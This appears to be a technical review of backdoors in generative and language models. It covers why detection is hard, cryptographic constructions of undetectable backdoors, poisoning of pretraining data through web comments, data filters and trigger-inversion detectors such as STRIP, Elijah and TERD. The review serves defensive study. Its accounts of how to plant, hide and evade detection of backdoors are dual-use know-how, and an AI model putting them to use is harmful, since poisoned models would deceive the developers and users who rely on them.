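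A generator has no short list of possible targets. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible target pictures. The target also need not be a particular picture. Lin and colleagues sort the targets of backdoors in diffusion models into five types: a fixed picture, a patch on an otherwise normal picture, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. They argue that defenders can't apply classifier defenses directly because the targets are so varied and diffusion models work differently from classifiers. A text-to-image model also has two inputs that could hold the trigger.

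Defenders therefore can't reuse the old tools unchanged, but they may still be able to search generators. An attacker wants a target that does some harm, which rules out nearly all of the 10^7,398 pictures. When Rawat and colleagues gave the target picture to a search program, it found an input that reproduced the target in nine of their eleven backdoored models. For those nine, a defender's main obstacle is that the target is unknown. Some later methods don't need the target because they search for signs that many backdoors share, such as a shift in the noise.

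### Why quality scores stay the same

A rare abnormal picture hardly changes the averages and spreads used to calculate FID. For example, if a single feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal pictures, and a value of 10 in a fixed target picture, the FID for this feature is about 0.18 when 1% of the output is the target. When the target is one picture in a million, the FID is about three billionths. FID's insensitivity to the target is therefore another result of the trigger's rarity rather than a separate obstacle to detection.

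Quality scores can reveal damage that the attacker did to ordinary outputs while planting the backdoor, but there is often little damage to find. Rawat and colleagues computed the Inception Score, which is higher when pictures are varied and easy for a classifier to recognize. On small color photographs, the clean generator scored 5.08 and the backdoored ones scored between 4.98 and 5.12.

A badly executed attack can be obvious. When Rawat and colleagues trained a digit generator from scratch with a trigger of 100 zeros, its FID was 277.5, compared with 7.7 for the clean model. They could not find a setting that gave both a good copy of the target and normal digits. But attackers can compute FID too, and would presumably discard such a model before publishing it, so a normal score is weak evidence that a model is clean.

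### When no one holds all the evidence

Different people may control the training data, the training code, the weights and the inputs, and someone who checks only one of these can find nothing wrong even if the check is perfect. For example, the images used to train the face generator can be clean, and the operator of a web service that records users' prompts may notice an odd character without knowing that it affects the model's output.

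These examples show how evidence can be missed, but they don't show how much detection would improve if everyone shared what they had. For a defender who can only send queries, there is a stronger argument, which uses the attack with a second generator and a switch:

G*(z) = T(z) if z is a trigger, and G(z) otherwise

Here G is a clean generator and T is one that produces the target. The combined model's output is identical to G's for every input except a trigger, so no number of queries will reveal the backdoor unless the tester guesses a trigger. Rawat and colleagues' theorem about spillover doesn't help, because the switch between G and T makes the model discontinuous, so even a trigger's nearest neighbor produces a normal picture.

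The argument needs no assumptions about cryptography and works for any kind of generator. But it applies only to customers who can't inspect the model's file. Expansion, which adds units to a clean generator, is a subtler way to build in a second path. Rawat and colleagues could identify it in their small models from the blocks of zeros in the weights, but in StyleGAN the extra layer's weights looked normal.

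### Backdoors that even the weights don't reveal

Cryptographers have studied whether an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone who reads every weight. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

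Under their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish classifiers produced by the firm's training program from those produced by an honest one. The tester can only send queries in the black-box version, but also gets the weights and the training data in the white-box version. The white-box guarantee is stronger because a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out.

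The black-box construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, gives the answer the attacker chose. The construction works with any classifier. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Someone who has seen several triggered inputs still can't make a new one, so blocking known triggers doesn't stop the attacker.

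The white-box construction applies to a much simpler type of model, a classifier that computes many randomly chosen features of the input and learns in training how to combine them. The attacker leaves the training program and data unchanged but replaces the random numbers used to choose the features with ones that contain a secret pattern. To tell these from ordinary random numbers, a tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, for networks with one hidden layer, that relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which here means finding, in noisy data, a direction with only a few nonzero entries.

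The proofs cover classifiers, not generators, and the white-box proofs cover only very simple classifiers. None of the proofs involves poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably fail their test, because statistical methods can detect the traces that poisoning leaves.

The assumptions still seem to hold despite an AI-discovered quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026. The attack targets certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, and Continuous Learning With Errors relies on lattices without it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic reported no better attack on these unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for them. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery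 is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that even against the structured lattices in current encryption standards, the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

Two doubts remain. CIRG assessed only lattices, so its statement doesn't apply to sparse PCA. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) also reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have found separate cryptographic weaknesses, which may or may not matter here. As of December 5, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in actual use.

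A more serious objection is that the backdoor in the lattice-based construction, though well hidden, gives its owner no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find hostile inputs that work better than the backdoor does.

Bogdanov and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor in a class of deeper networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve differences, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The trainer picks the first layer so that adding a secret pattern to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. If the layer compresses n numbers to m, no test, even with unlimited computing power, can distinguish the backdoored weights from clean ones with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring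 factors that grow slowly. For a million numbers compressed to 100, that is 1%. But the backdoor only makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output, so the attacker can't use it to make the model generate a chosen target.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) comes closer to generative models. It covers any training method followed by obfuscation, which rewrites the finished network so that nobody can work out how it operates. It also extends the idea to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this obfuscation is far too inefficient to use, and that the backdoor-free models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits too. A buyer who expected an ordinary language model and received an obfuscated one would already have reason to be suspicious.

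The choice of comparison also matters for finished models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes backdoored pretrained classifiers that an efficient tester can't distinguish from clean ones with random noise added to their weights. A buyer who can get the publisher's original file doesn't need to tell them apart, because both differ from the original and the buyer could reject either for that reason alone.

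### Why poisoned examples can't hide a secret rule

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) contains a proof that favors the defender when a backdoor is planted only through poisoned examples. The proof covers triggers that follow a rule, such as a style of writing, so the attacker can keep making new ones. The defender tries to work out the rule from examples of triggered and untriggered inputs.

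The attacker's training program has already turned labeled examples into a model that recognizes triggers. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same program and get a model that recognizes them about as well. If no efficient program can learn a rule, the attacker can't plant it through poisoned examples.

The defender's error rate is at most

ε₁ · Pr[trigger] + ε₀ · Pr[no trigger]

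where ε₁ is the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails and ε₀ is the share of other inputs that set it off. If the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and goes off on 2% of other inputs, and half of the inputs are triggered, the defender's error is at most 6%.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The secret rule depended either on the number in a single position or on all 16 numbers, combined using secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples of the single-position rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. With the rule that combined all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. On three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words as triggers, the attacker averaged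 79% to 90% and the defender 80% to 88%.

This rules out a poisoned-data version of the signature backdoor, at least against a defender who has the weights and enough examples. But the examples are hard to get. Kaneko notes that having the weights does not by itself provide representative triggers, and that the proof is about reconstructing a rule, not detecting a backdoor. Before an incident, the defender still has to find a first triggered input, so the proof will be most useful afterward, when investigators have some.

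### Traces that poisoning leaves

In practice, most attackers don't achieve anything like cryptographic secrecy. Their methods leave traces, and some of these are visible without the trigger.

Traces of a backdoor include the shifted noise in attacks on diffusion models, extra marks in generated pictures, and triggers made of common words that work when only part of the phrase is present. If the attack has a fixed target, another trace is that the triggered pictures are all nearly the same even though the noise differs each time.

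Attackers can avoid some of these traces. One newer attack keeps poisoned and clean pictures statistically alike, and a backdoor can avoid uniform outputs by producing varied pictures of horses. But avoiding one trace may create another, and few attackers can test for all of them.

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found a less obvious trace of a backdoor in text-to-image models. They used the attack by Struppek and colleagues to train a text encoder so that a trigger would make pictures black and white. In one example without the trigger, they asked the model for a black and white photo of a cat, and it produced a color picture.

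To measure the effect, Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects with six ways of asking for a black-and-white picture, such as "grayscale photo". For comparison, they combined the same subjects with six neutral phrases, such as "studio photo". They passed all 240 prompts through the clean and backdoored encoders and computed

drift = 1 − cos(clean encoding, backdoored encoding)

The cosine is 1 when the two encodings point in the same direction, so a drift of 0 means the direction has not changed. Prompts about black-and-white pictures drifted 9.4 times as much on average as the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style and 1.5 when it was a dog.

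Chen and Zhu suggest that the drift comes from a conflict in training. The attacker's loss moves the encodings of triggered prompts toward the target's encoding but also penalizes changes to the encodings of clean prompts. The target's encoding hardly changes, but the encodings around it shift. For a prompt that differs from the target by a small amount δ, they approximate the drift as the target's own drift plus J · δ, where J measures how quickly the drift changes nearby. They found that J was larger around the target style than around unrelated prompts.

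The generated pictures changed as well. For the black-and-white attack, Chen and Zhu used a separate clean model to score how well each picture matched its prompt. Scores for the affected prompts fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, while those for neutral prompts stayed about the same. An average over ordinary prompts would mostly hide this drop. If 1% of the test prompts asked for black-and-white pictures and their scores each fell by 0.10, the overall average would fall by only 0.001.

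Not all attacks have this effect. With a dog as the target, Chen and Zhu found no significant difference in picture scores between related and unrelated prompts (p = 0.83). They point to greater losses among the worst-affected dog prompts, but the evidence is thin. At the 5% mark, the loss was 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the 1% mark the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. The attack that adds a new dictionary entry without changing the rest of the encoder also had little effect on untriggered prompts.

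Computing the drift requires a clean copy of the encoder, and a defender who has one can compare the files directly. The damaged pictures are more useful because anyone can see that a picture is in color when the prompt asked for black and white. They also narrow the search, because a tester who can't try every possible trigger could instead request several hundred common styles and look for ones the model handles unusually badly. But clean models also fail on some styles, and Chen and Zhu did not measure how often such a test would catch a backdoor or raise a false alarm.

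### Which reasons are proved

| Reason that detection is hard | Support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples almost never include the trigger | Measured on eleven small generators, and proved only to have a chance above zero under certain conditions | Some attacks spill over |
| Queries can't reveal a built-in switch | Proved, except for a lucky guess | The model's file shows the switch |
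| Generators have no list of labels | Argued | The defender may guess the target or search for common signs |
| Quality scores stay the same | Measured for many attacks | Some attacks damage ordinary output |
| Different people hold the evidence | Argued from how the attacks work | A defender may hold several parts |
| The weights don't reveal the backdoor | Proved for some classifiers, under cryptographic assumptions | Not proved for ordinary generators or for poisoned data |

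The two proofs that favor the attacker apply only if the attacker controls more than the data. The attacker has to choose the architecture to plant the switch, and has to choose the random numbers used in training to plant the hidden pattern in the weights. A company that trains a generator from scratch with its own code is exposed to neither attack. Its training data may still contain poisoned examples, but it holds the data, the weights and the training records, and no proof shows that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone with all three.

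## Checking the training data

A company that owns its training data can start checking it before training a model. These checks protect only against tampering with the examples, so they would miss a contractor's changes to the training code.

### Provenance and version control

When a dataset is only a list of web addresses, the pictures at those addresses can change. A company can protect itself by keeping its own copy, recording where and when it got each item, and storing a hash of every file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). If the dataset's publisher also supplies hashes, a mismatch shows that somebody replaced the picture after the list came out. Comparing hashes doesn't detect items that were already poisoned when the publisher collected them.

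A trustworthy website can also carry text from strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text posted in comment sections could reach a language model's training data. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then replaced comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text. The text survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters of Dolma 3, a public dataset. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The real figure may be lower, because saved copies have no spam protection.

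Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing snapshots of a page to find newly added text. These precautions are sensible, but the researchers did not measure how much poison they would stop. Hu and colleagues also recommend trusted sources over anonymous web text.

### Duplicates and mismatched captions

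Removing duplicates works against attackers who reuse the same text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that website owners use to feed junk to AI crawlers. Common Crawl had captured 179 pages from one homemade tool, but only 55 were distinct, so deduplication would remove most of them. Two other tools kept generating new text, and only 16 of their 525 captures were duplicates. Deduplication had no effect on the comments planted by Graf and colleagues.

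A defender can also check whether each picture matches its caption. CLIP, a type of model trained on captioned pictures, turns a picture and a caption into two vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions if the picture and caption match. The defender can discard pairs with low similarity. This should catch a picture of a golf ball captioned as a garbage truck, or a picture of a cat whose caption contains a trigger and the word "dog". It is not yet known how much backdoor poison this would catch in practice.

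Checking whether captions match their pictures gives no grounds for rejecting a picture with an accurate caption. A picture of a golf ball with a faint pattern added would pass if its caption said "golf ball", and so would the pictures in the attack that splits a copyrighted picture into accurately described pieces.

The scoring model may also have a backdoor. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, poisoned 0.01% of a CLIP model's training pairs, and a small patch then made the model label almost any picture a banana. Such a model would probably rate the poisoned pairs as good matches, so a defender should use a scoring model trained on different data.

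### Filters for text

Pretraining text usually has no separate labels to check, so developers rely on quality filters. Zhang and colleagues tested such filters on Poison Fountain, a service that gives crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate errors. This tests whether the filters catch bad content, although the service does not plant a trigger. The researchers checked 164 code samples by hand and found defects such as broken logic in 66.5% of them. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, a public code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. The service's code passed because it was well formed, which is what the filters check.

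Three public filtering pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text. They removed text because it was formatted like technical documentation, not because it was wrong. The strictest pipeline kept only 0.2% of real documentation.

Quality filters can still catch poisoned text that attackers haven't tried to disguise. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes poisoned texts that teach a model a secret response without containing the trigger itself. A standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality, but the researchers had not tried to make them look natural.

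Filtering is easier when the defender knows what to look for. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats. A list of terms cleared about 92% of the documents, and a small classifier checked the rest, using 0.83% as much computing as training the model. A backdoor defender does not know the trigger but could search for text the attacker is likely to want the model to produce, such as commands that download and run a script. But many legitimate installation guides contain such commands, so someone would have to sort through the matches.

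### Three detectors that look for shortcuts

A backdoored classifier tends to rely on the trigger and ignore the rest of the picture. Three detectors exploit this. To use them on a dataset, the defender trains a classifier on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor, and then tests each picture with that classifier.

STRIP, introduced by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blends a picture with several others and watches the classifier's answers. In one example, a square in the corner made a classifier read any digit as a 7. When the researchers blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the answers varied. When the 8 had the square, the answer was always 7. STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy, averaged over the blends:

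H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to label i. Probabilities spread evenly over four digits give an entropy of 2, while certainty about one digit gives 0. Low entropy suggests a trigger, so STRIP flags inputs whose entropy falls below a threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean inputs, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

Cognitive Distillation, from Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, looks for the smallest part of a picture that produces the same output as the whole. It gives each pixel a mask value between 0 (replace with random noise) and 1 (keep), and adjusts the mask m to minimize

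|f(x) − f(x′)| + α · |m| + β · TV(m)

where f is the classifier's output, x the original picture and x′ the masked one. The first term keeps the output the same, the second keeps the mask small, and the third makes it smooth. In a picture of 1,024 pixels, a clean horse might need a mask that adds up to 300, while a poisoned picture might need only 30 for part of the trigger. A small total is therefore suspicious, even if the trigger covers the whole picture.

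FCT, short for feature consistency towards transformations, comes from Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*. It rotates and distorts each picture and measures how far the classifier's internal features move:

‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

In this formula, f(x) is the list of features and τ(x) is the transformed picture. If two features change from 2 and 5 to 2.5 and 5, the score is 0.25. If they change to 5 and 1 instead, the score is 9 + 16 = 25, which is much more suspicious. In STRIP, by contrast, stable results are the sign of a trigger. The methods probably differ because STRIP's blending leaves a strong trigger recognizable, while rotation disrupts the pattern that the classifier memorized.

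How well a detector works depends heavily on the type of trigger. On a set of small color photographs with 5% of them poisoned, Huang, Ma and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.98 for STRIP when the trigger was a patch, but only 0.52 when it was a photo filter over the whole picture. Cognitive Distillation scored 0.94 and 0.98 on the same two triggers, and averaged 0.96 in tests covering 12 attacks. FCT's original tests all used 10% poison, which is far more than many outside attackers could supply.

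### Outliers among captioned pictures

Web pictures have captions instead of a fixed set of labels, and poison may be much rarer. For this setting, Huang, Erfani and colleagues trained a CLIP model on the suspect data and looked for pictures that were unusually far from their neighbors in its internal representation. One of their scores is the average of

(distance from the picture to its 16th neighbor) / (distance from a neighbor to that neighbor's own 16th neighbor)

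taken over the 16 nearest neighbors. If the picture's distance is 0.8 and each neighbor's is 0.4, the score is 2, which suggests an outlier. Poisoned pictures resemble one another, so they might be expected to form a dense group. But the method compares random batches of 1,024 pictures, and at a poison rate of 0.01% a batch seldom contains two poisoned ones.

With one type of image network, the score's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every attack with false captions. The researchers then removed the most suspicious 10% of the data, as ranked by a closely related score, and retrained the model. Most attacks then succeeded less than 1% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. Detection took 15 minutes on four graphics processors for a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, but training the CLIP model beforehand took about 100 processor-hours.

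Correctly captioned poison was harder to find. The AUROC was 0.97 with the first network and 0.71 with another, although the attack on the second succeeded only 19% of the time. Cognitive Distillation scored about 0.5 with both, no better than guessing, even though it had reached 0.99 against a correctly labeled attack on an ordinary classifier. These tests covered only triggers in pictures, but a text-to-image model's trigger is more likely to be in the caption, where this method may not find it.

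The search also found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. The dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang, Erfani and colleagues recovered a pattern that acted as a trigger for the cake, with a success rate of 92% in their own model and 99% in a public one. A search for near-duplicates might have found these pictures without training a model.

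### Testing generated pictures instead

Because a generator can amplify a planted mark, Pan and colleagues also ran the three detectors on generated pictures. They trained a diffusion model on the suspect data, generated as many pictures as the training set contained, and tested them with a classifier trained on the same data. The marks were their black-and-white square and a faint cartoon cat over the whole picture. The table shows AUROC at 5% poison, first on the training pictures and then on the generated ones.

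| Dataset and mark | Cognitive Distillation | STRIP | FCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 0.956 → 0.970 | 0.852 → 0.942 | 0.895 → 0.920 |
| ImageNette, faint cat | 0.561 → 0.766 | 0.873 → 0.990 | 0.692 → 0.797 |
| Caltech15, square | 0.861 → 0.946 | 0.691 → 0.723 | 0.795 → 0.796 |
| Caltech15, faint cat | 0.612 → 0.682 | 0.800 → 0.828 | 0.760 → 0.833 |
| Small color photographs, square | 0.968 → 0.970 | 0.865 → 0.925 | 0.891 → 0.926 |
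| Small color photographs, faint cat | 0.820 → 0.961 | 0.925 → 0.926 | 0.854 → 0.861 |

The gains were most impressive for the faint cat on ImageNette, where STRIP became almost perfect and Cognitive Distillation went from little better than guessing to moderately useful. Scores improved in all 54 comparisons across the datasets, marks and poison rates, but 32 of the gains were below 0.05. With 1% poison, Cognitive Distillation's score for the faint cat on ImageNette rose only from 0.553 to 0.581.

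The test may also have been easier than a real investigation. Pan and colleagues say they used the target class's prompt in all their Stable Diffusion experiments. If that includes this one, they generated the pictures most likely to have the mark, while a defender would have to try every class.

Each diffusion model took about 24 hours to train on four graphics processors, and generating the pictures took up to three more hours on one. That is reasonable for a company that is training the generator anyway and can test it before release, but it is a lot of computing time for screening data that the company may reject. The method might help with correctly captioned poison, since the generator amplified the mark in that case too, but the detector test covered only mislabeled pictures.

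### Is 50 few enough?

Suppose 1,000 items (0.1%) in a dataset of one million are poisoned. A filter that catches 95% of the poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones removes 950 poisoned items and 9,990 clean ones. It leaves 50 poisoned items, about 0.005% of the remaining data.

Losing 1% of the clean data is usually tolerable, but the risk from 50 poisoned items depends on the attack and the stage of training. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a simple trigger by fine-tuning, though 100 poisoned documents were not enough in their pretraining tests. I would therefore not treat 50 as safe for a fine-tuning dataset. That number is more reassuring for pretraining, but no experiment has established one that is safe for every behavior.

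The same filter misses more poisoned items as the dataset grows. With 100 million items and the same poison rate, it would miss 5,000. To miss only 50, it would have to catch 99.95% of the poison. This is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall, which means catching almost every poisoned item. An attacker who can add data easily may also offset a 95% filter by supplying 20 times as much poison.

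Running the same filter again will not help much, because the surviving items are the ones it cannot detect. A second filter that checks for something else may catch them. If it also caught 95%, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, it would leave two or three of the 50 on average. But a caption check and a quality filter could easily miss the same poisoned examples if those are accurate and well written.

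### Tracing a suspicious output

Sometimes the defender notices a strange output first and has to find the training examples responsible. If the output is a picture, the defender can search the training data for the closest match to it. Pan and colleagues did this with software designed to detect copied images, which converts each picture into a list of features and compares the lists by cosine similarity. Even matches with a score of 0.3 looked strikingly alike.

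Searching the training data for the closest matches to an output works best when the model has memorized a picture. If the poison consists of separate pieces of a copyrighted image, the closest matches may all be clean. A match also doesn't prove that the training picture caused the output. Stronger evidence would come from removing the suspected examples, retraining the model and seeing whether the behavior disappears, but few companies can afford to repeat a large training run for each suspicion.

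For text, an investigator can search for a distinctive phrase, command or web address from the output. If the search finds a poisoned document, the investigator can use the download records to look for others from the same source. Zhang and colleagues used crawl records because they could not identify Poison Fountain's pages by their content, as the service generates new text for every request. A company that kept only the cleaned text, without addresses and dates, could not use this method.

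## Searching a finished model for a hidden trigger

Someone who downloads a generative model usually gets its weights but not its training data. They can still inspect the file, study the network's structure, and search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

Microsoft warns that a model file can contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads it, and recommends malware scanning as the first line of defense. Such a scan won't reveal a backdoor that training has put into the weights, because the weights are numbers rather than executable code.

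### Reading the structure

Rawat and colleagues list several warning signs a defender can look for without running the model. The most obvious is a second path through the network, such as a switch that sends triggered inputs to another generator. Some legitimate models also have parallel branches, so the defender should compare the network with the published description of its architecture.

Expansion, the attack that adds units to a clean generator, leaves a subtler sign. Suppose a layer turns 100 numbers into 100 others, which takes 10,000 weights. If the attacker doubles its size, it has 40,000 weights. But the old and new units must not affect each other, so the weights form four blocks:

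| | From original units | From added units |
|---|---|---|
| To original units | Original weights | Zeros |
| To added units | Zeros | Attacker's weights |

Half of the 40,000 weights are exactly zero. A defender should look for blocks of zeros, but also count the zeros and try regrouping the units, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. This check would still miss the expanded StyleGAN.

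Unusually large biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, may be a sign of a trigger far outside the normal input range, like the −100 that Salem and colleagues used. A network may also be suspiciously large for its task, but it is hard to say how large is too large, because clean networks vary too: one of the two clean digit generators that Rawat and colleagues used had more than ten times as many weights as the other.

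The publisher's instructions can also be a warning sign. Most generators take noise from a single bell curve. If the publisher prescribes a more elaborate distribution, such as a mixture of many bell curves, it may have gaps that ordinary sampling never reaches. The theorem that random sampling always has some chance of exposing a backdoor would not apply to a trigger in one of these gaps.

Other signs appear only when the model runs. Some neurons may stay inactive on all ordinary inputs, although this happens in clean networks too. The output may be unusually sensitive to tiny changes in the input or the weights. Defenders should also check the gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. Automated trigger searches follow these gradients, and an attacker can add operations that make them vanish or turn them into noise.

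None of these checks reliably catches the retraining attack, which keeps the original architecture and changes only the weight values. To detect it, the defender has to search for inputs that activate the backdoor.

### Searching for a suspected target

Random sampling almost never hits a trigger, but a search can work toward one. Rawat and colleagues started with a random input z, generated a picture, and measured how far it was from a suspected target x. They then used the gradients to adjust z repeatedly, looking for

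min ‖G(z) − x‖²

where G is the generator. They ran each search from five random starting points. The table shows the squared distance between the target, again the devil's face, and the best match. Where they had tried several triggers, it gives the result for the one that was hardest to find.

| Generator | Digits, GAN | Digits, variational autoencoder | Small color photographs, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
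| Clean | 821 | 961 | 263 |
| Two discriminators | 0.08 | – | 0.22 |
| Combined loss, from scratch | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Combined loss, retraining | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Combined loss, expansion | 816 | 0.02 | 363 |

The nine near-perfect matches are at least 500 times closer than anything the search found in the corresponding clean models. They include matches from all three retrained models, which structural inspection would miss.

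The search failed on both expanded GANs. Rawat and colleagues suspect that splitting the network into separate parts makes the gradients vanish. They got better results by searching for inputs that strongly activated the added units, but this requires knowing which units the attacker added. A defender could identify those units by spotting the blocks of zeros, but the blocks alone would be good reason to reject the model. The search worked on the expanded autoencoder, perhaps because that network was much smaller.

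The bigger limitation is that the researchers gave the search the exact target. A real defender has to guess the target, perhaps by trying pictures that would be illegal or embarrassing for the company to produce. Rawat and colleagues suggest that a defender without a guess could search for outputs unusually far from ordinary ones, but their published figures come from searches that were given the target.

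A defender also has to search the model's real inputs. StyleGAN's image-generating network can produce many unrelated images if someone sets its 18 internal vectors separately. Finding a stop sign that way would not show that the model has a backdoor, because a clean StyleGAN can produce one too.

### Elijah: finding the trigger without knowing the target

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a trigger inversion method for diffusion models that doesn't require guessing the backdoor's target output. Trigger inversion uses optimization to search for an input change that makes a model behave as if backdoored.

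The method relies on the shifted noise in the early attacks on diffusion models. On ordinary noise, the network's predictions average out to about zero, but on noise with BadDiffusion's trigger they average out to a fraction of the trigger. An and colleagues therefore look for a pattern τ that minimizes

‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

Here M is the network's prediction, ε is random noise, T is the noisiest step, and E means the average over many draws of ε. λ is the fraction of τ expected in the average prediction, set to 0.5 for the standard type of diffusion model. If a pixel of τ is 0.8, the average prediction for that pixel should be 0.4. An average of 0.37 would leave an error of 0.03. The program adjusts all the pixels of τ together to reduce the total error.

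This search returns some pattern for every model, including clean ones, so the second step is to try the pattern out. The defender adds τ to a batch of fresh noise and generates a picture from each. If the model has a backdoor and τ is close enough to the trigger, the pictures should all show the target. An and colleagues measure this with a uniformity score, the average distance between pairs of pictures:

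S = average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Despite the name, a low score means the pictures are alike. Three one-pixel pictures with values of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 score about 0.013, while three with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 score about 0.53.

A second measure is total variation, or how much neighboring pixels differ. Clean models tend to produce poor, noisy pictures when their input contains a strange pattern, while a backdoor's target image is usually a proper picture with less variation.

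Finally, the defender needs a rule for deciding from the two measures whether the model is backdoored. They can train a small classifier if they have both clean models and models backdoored by some other attack. If they have only clean models, they can set a threshold that wrongly flags a chosen share of them, such as 5%.

An and colleagues tested the method on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, with 13 samplers. The backdoored models came from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, the three attacks of this kind known at the time. Accuracy was 98% for TrojDiff and rounded to 100% for the other two. The search needs no training data, so someone who has only the model's weights can use it.

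They also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. They added a term to the attacker's loss to make the backdoor resist their method, and found that training then failed to plant the backdoor. This was reassuring in 2023, but it ruled out only one way of evading the search.

### What TERD and PureDiffusion changed

Two of Elijah's assumptions don't hold for every attack. It assumes that all triggered pictures look alike, but TrojDiff can also produce varied targets, such as different horses, which would give a high uniformity score. It also assumes that λ is 0.5, but the right value for TrojDiff is 0, because TrojDiff trains its network to predict only the plain noise.

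*TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing λ by comparing the network's predictions for two different noises that contain the same candidate trigger. Suppose the trigger adds an unknown 0.2 to every prediction. For noise values of 0.7 and 0.1, the network predicts 0.9 and 0.3. The predictions differ by 0.6, as do the noise values, so the unknown amount cancels out. The search looks for a pattern that makes these two differences match. It also gives a small reward for larger patterns, so that it doesn't return a pattern of all zeros.

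The search has two stages. The first finds a rough trigger, using random noise in place of the target because the target is almost invisible at the noisiest steps. The second generates a picture from that trigger in ten steps, then refines the trigger using the picture as an estimate of the target.

Mo and colleagues then examine the trigger itself instead of the pictures it produces. For each pixel, they compute how far the triggered noise is from ordinary noise, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the trigger shifts a pixel's noise by r without changing its spread, this is r²/2. They take the average and the variance over all pixels because different triggers show up in different ways. Consider two triggers in a picture with 100 pixel values:

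| Trigger | Divergence per affected pixel | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: 4 pixels shifted by 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Whole picture: 100 pixels shifted by 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

A patch gives a high variance, and a strong pattern over the whole picture gives a high average. When the model is clean, the search should end with both near zero.

TERD made no mistakes in the main test, which used 100 clean models and 120 backdoored models for each attack. Mo and colleagues also tested Elijah. The table shows the share of backdoored models each method caught, followed by the share of clean models it wrongly flagged.

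| Attack | Elijah, rule trained on clean and backdoored models | Elijah, threshold from clean models only | TERD, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 52% / 0% | 22% / 32% | 100% / 0% |
| TrojDiff | 100% / 100% | 48% / 40% | 100% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 62% / 97% | 58% / 50% | 100% / 0% |

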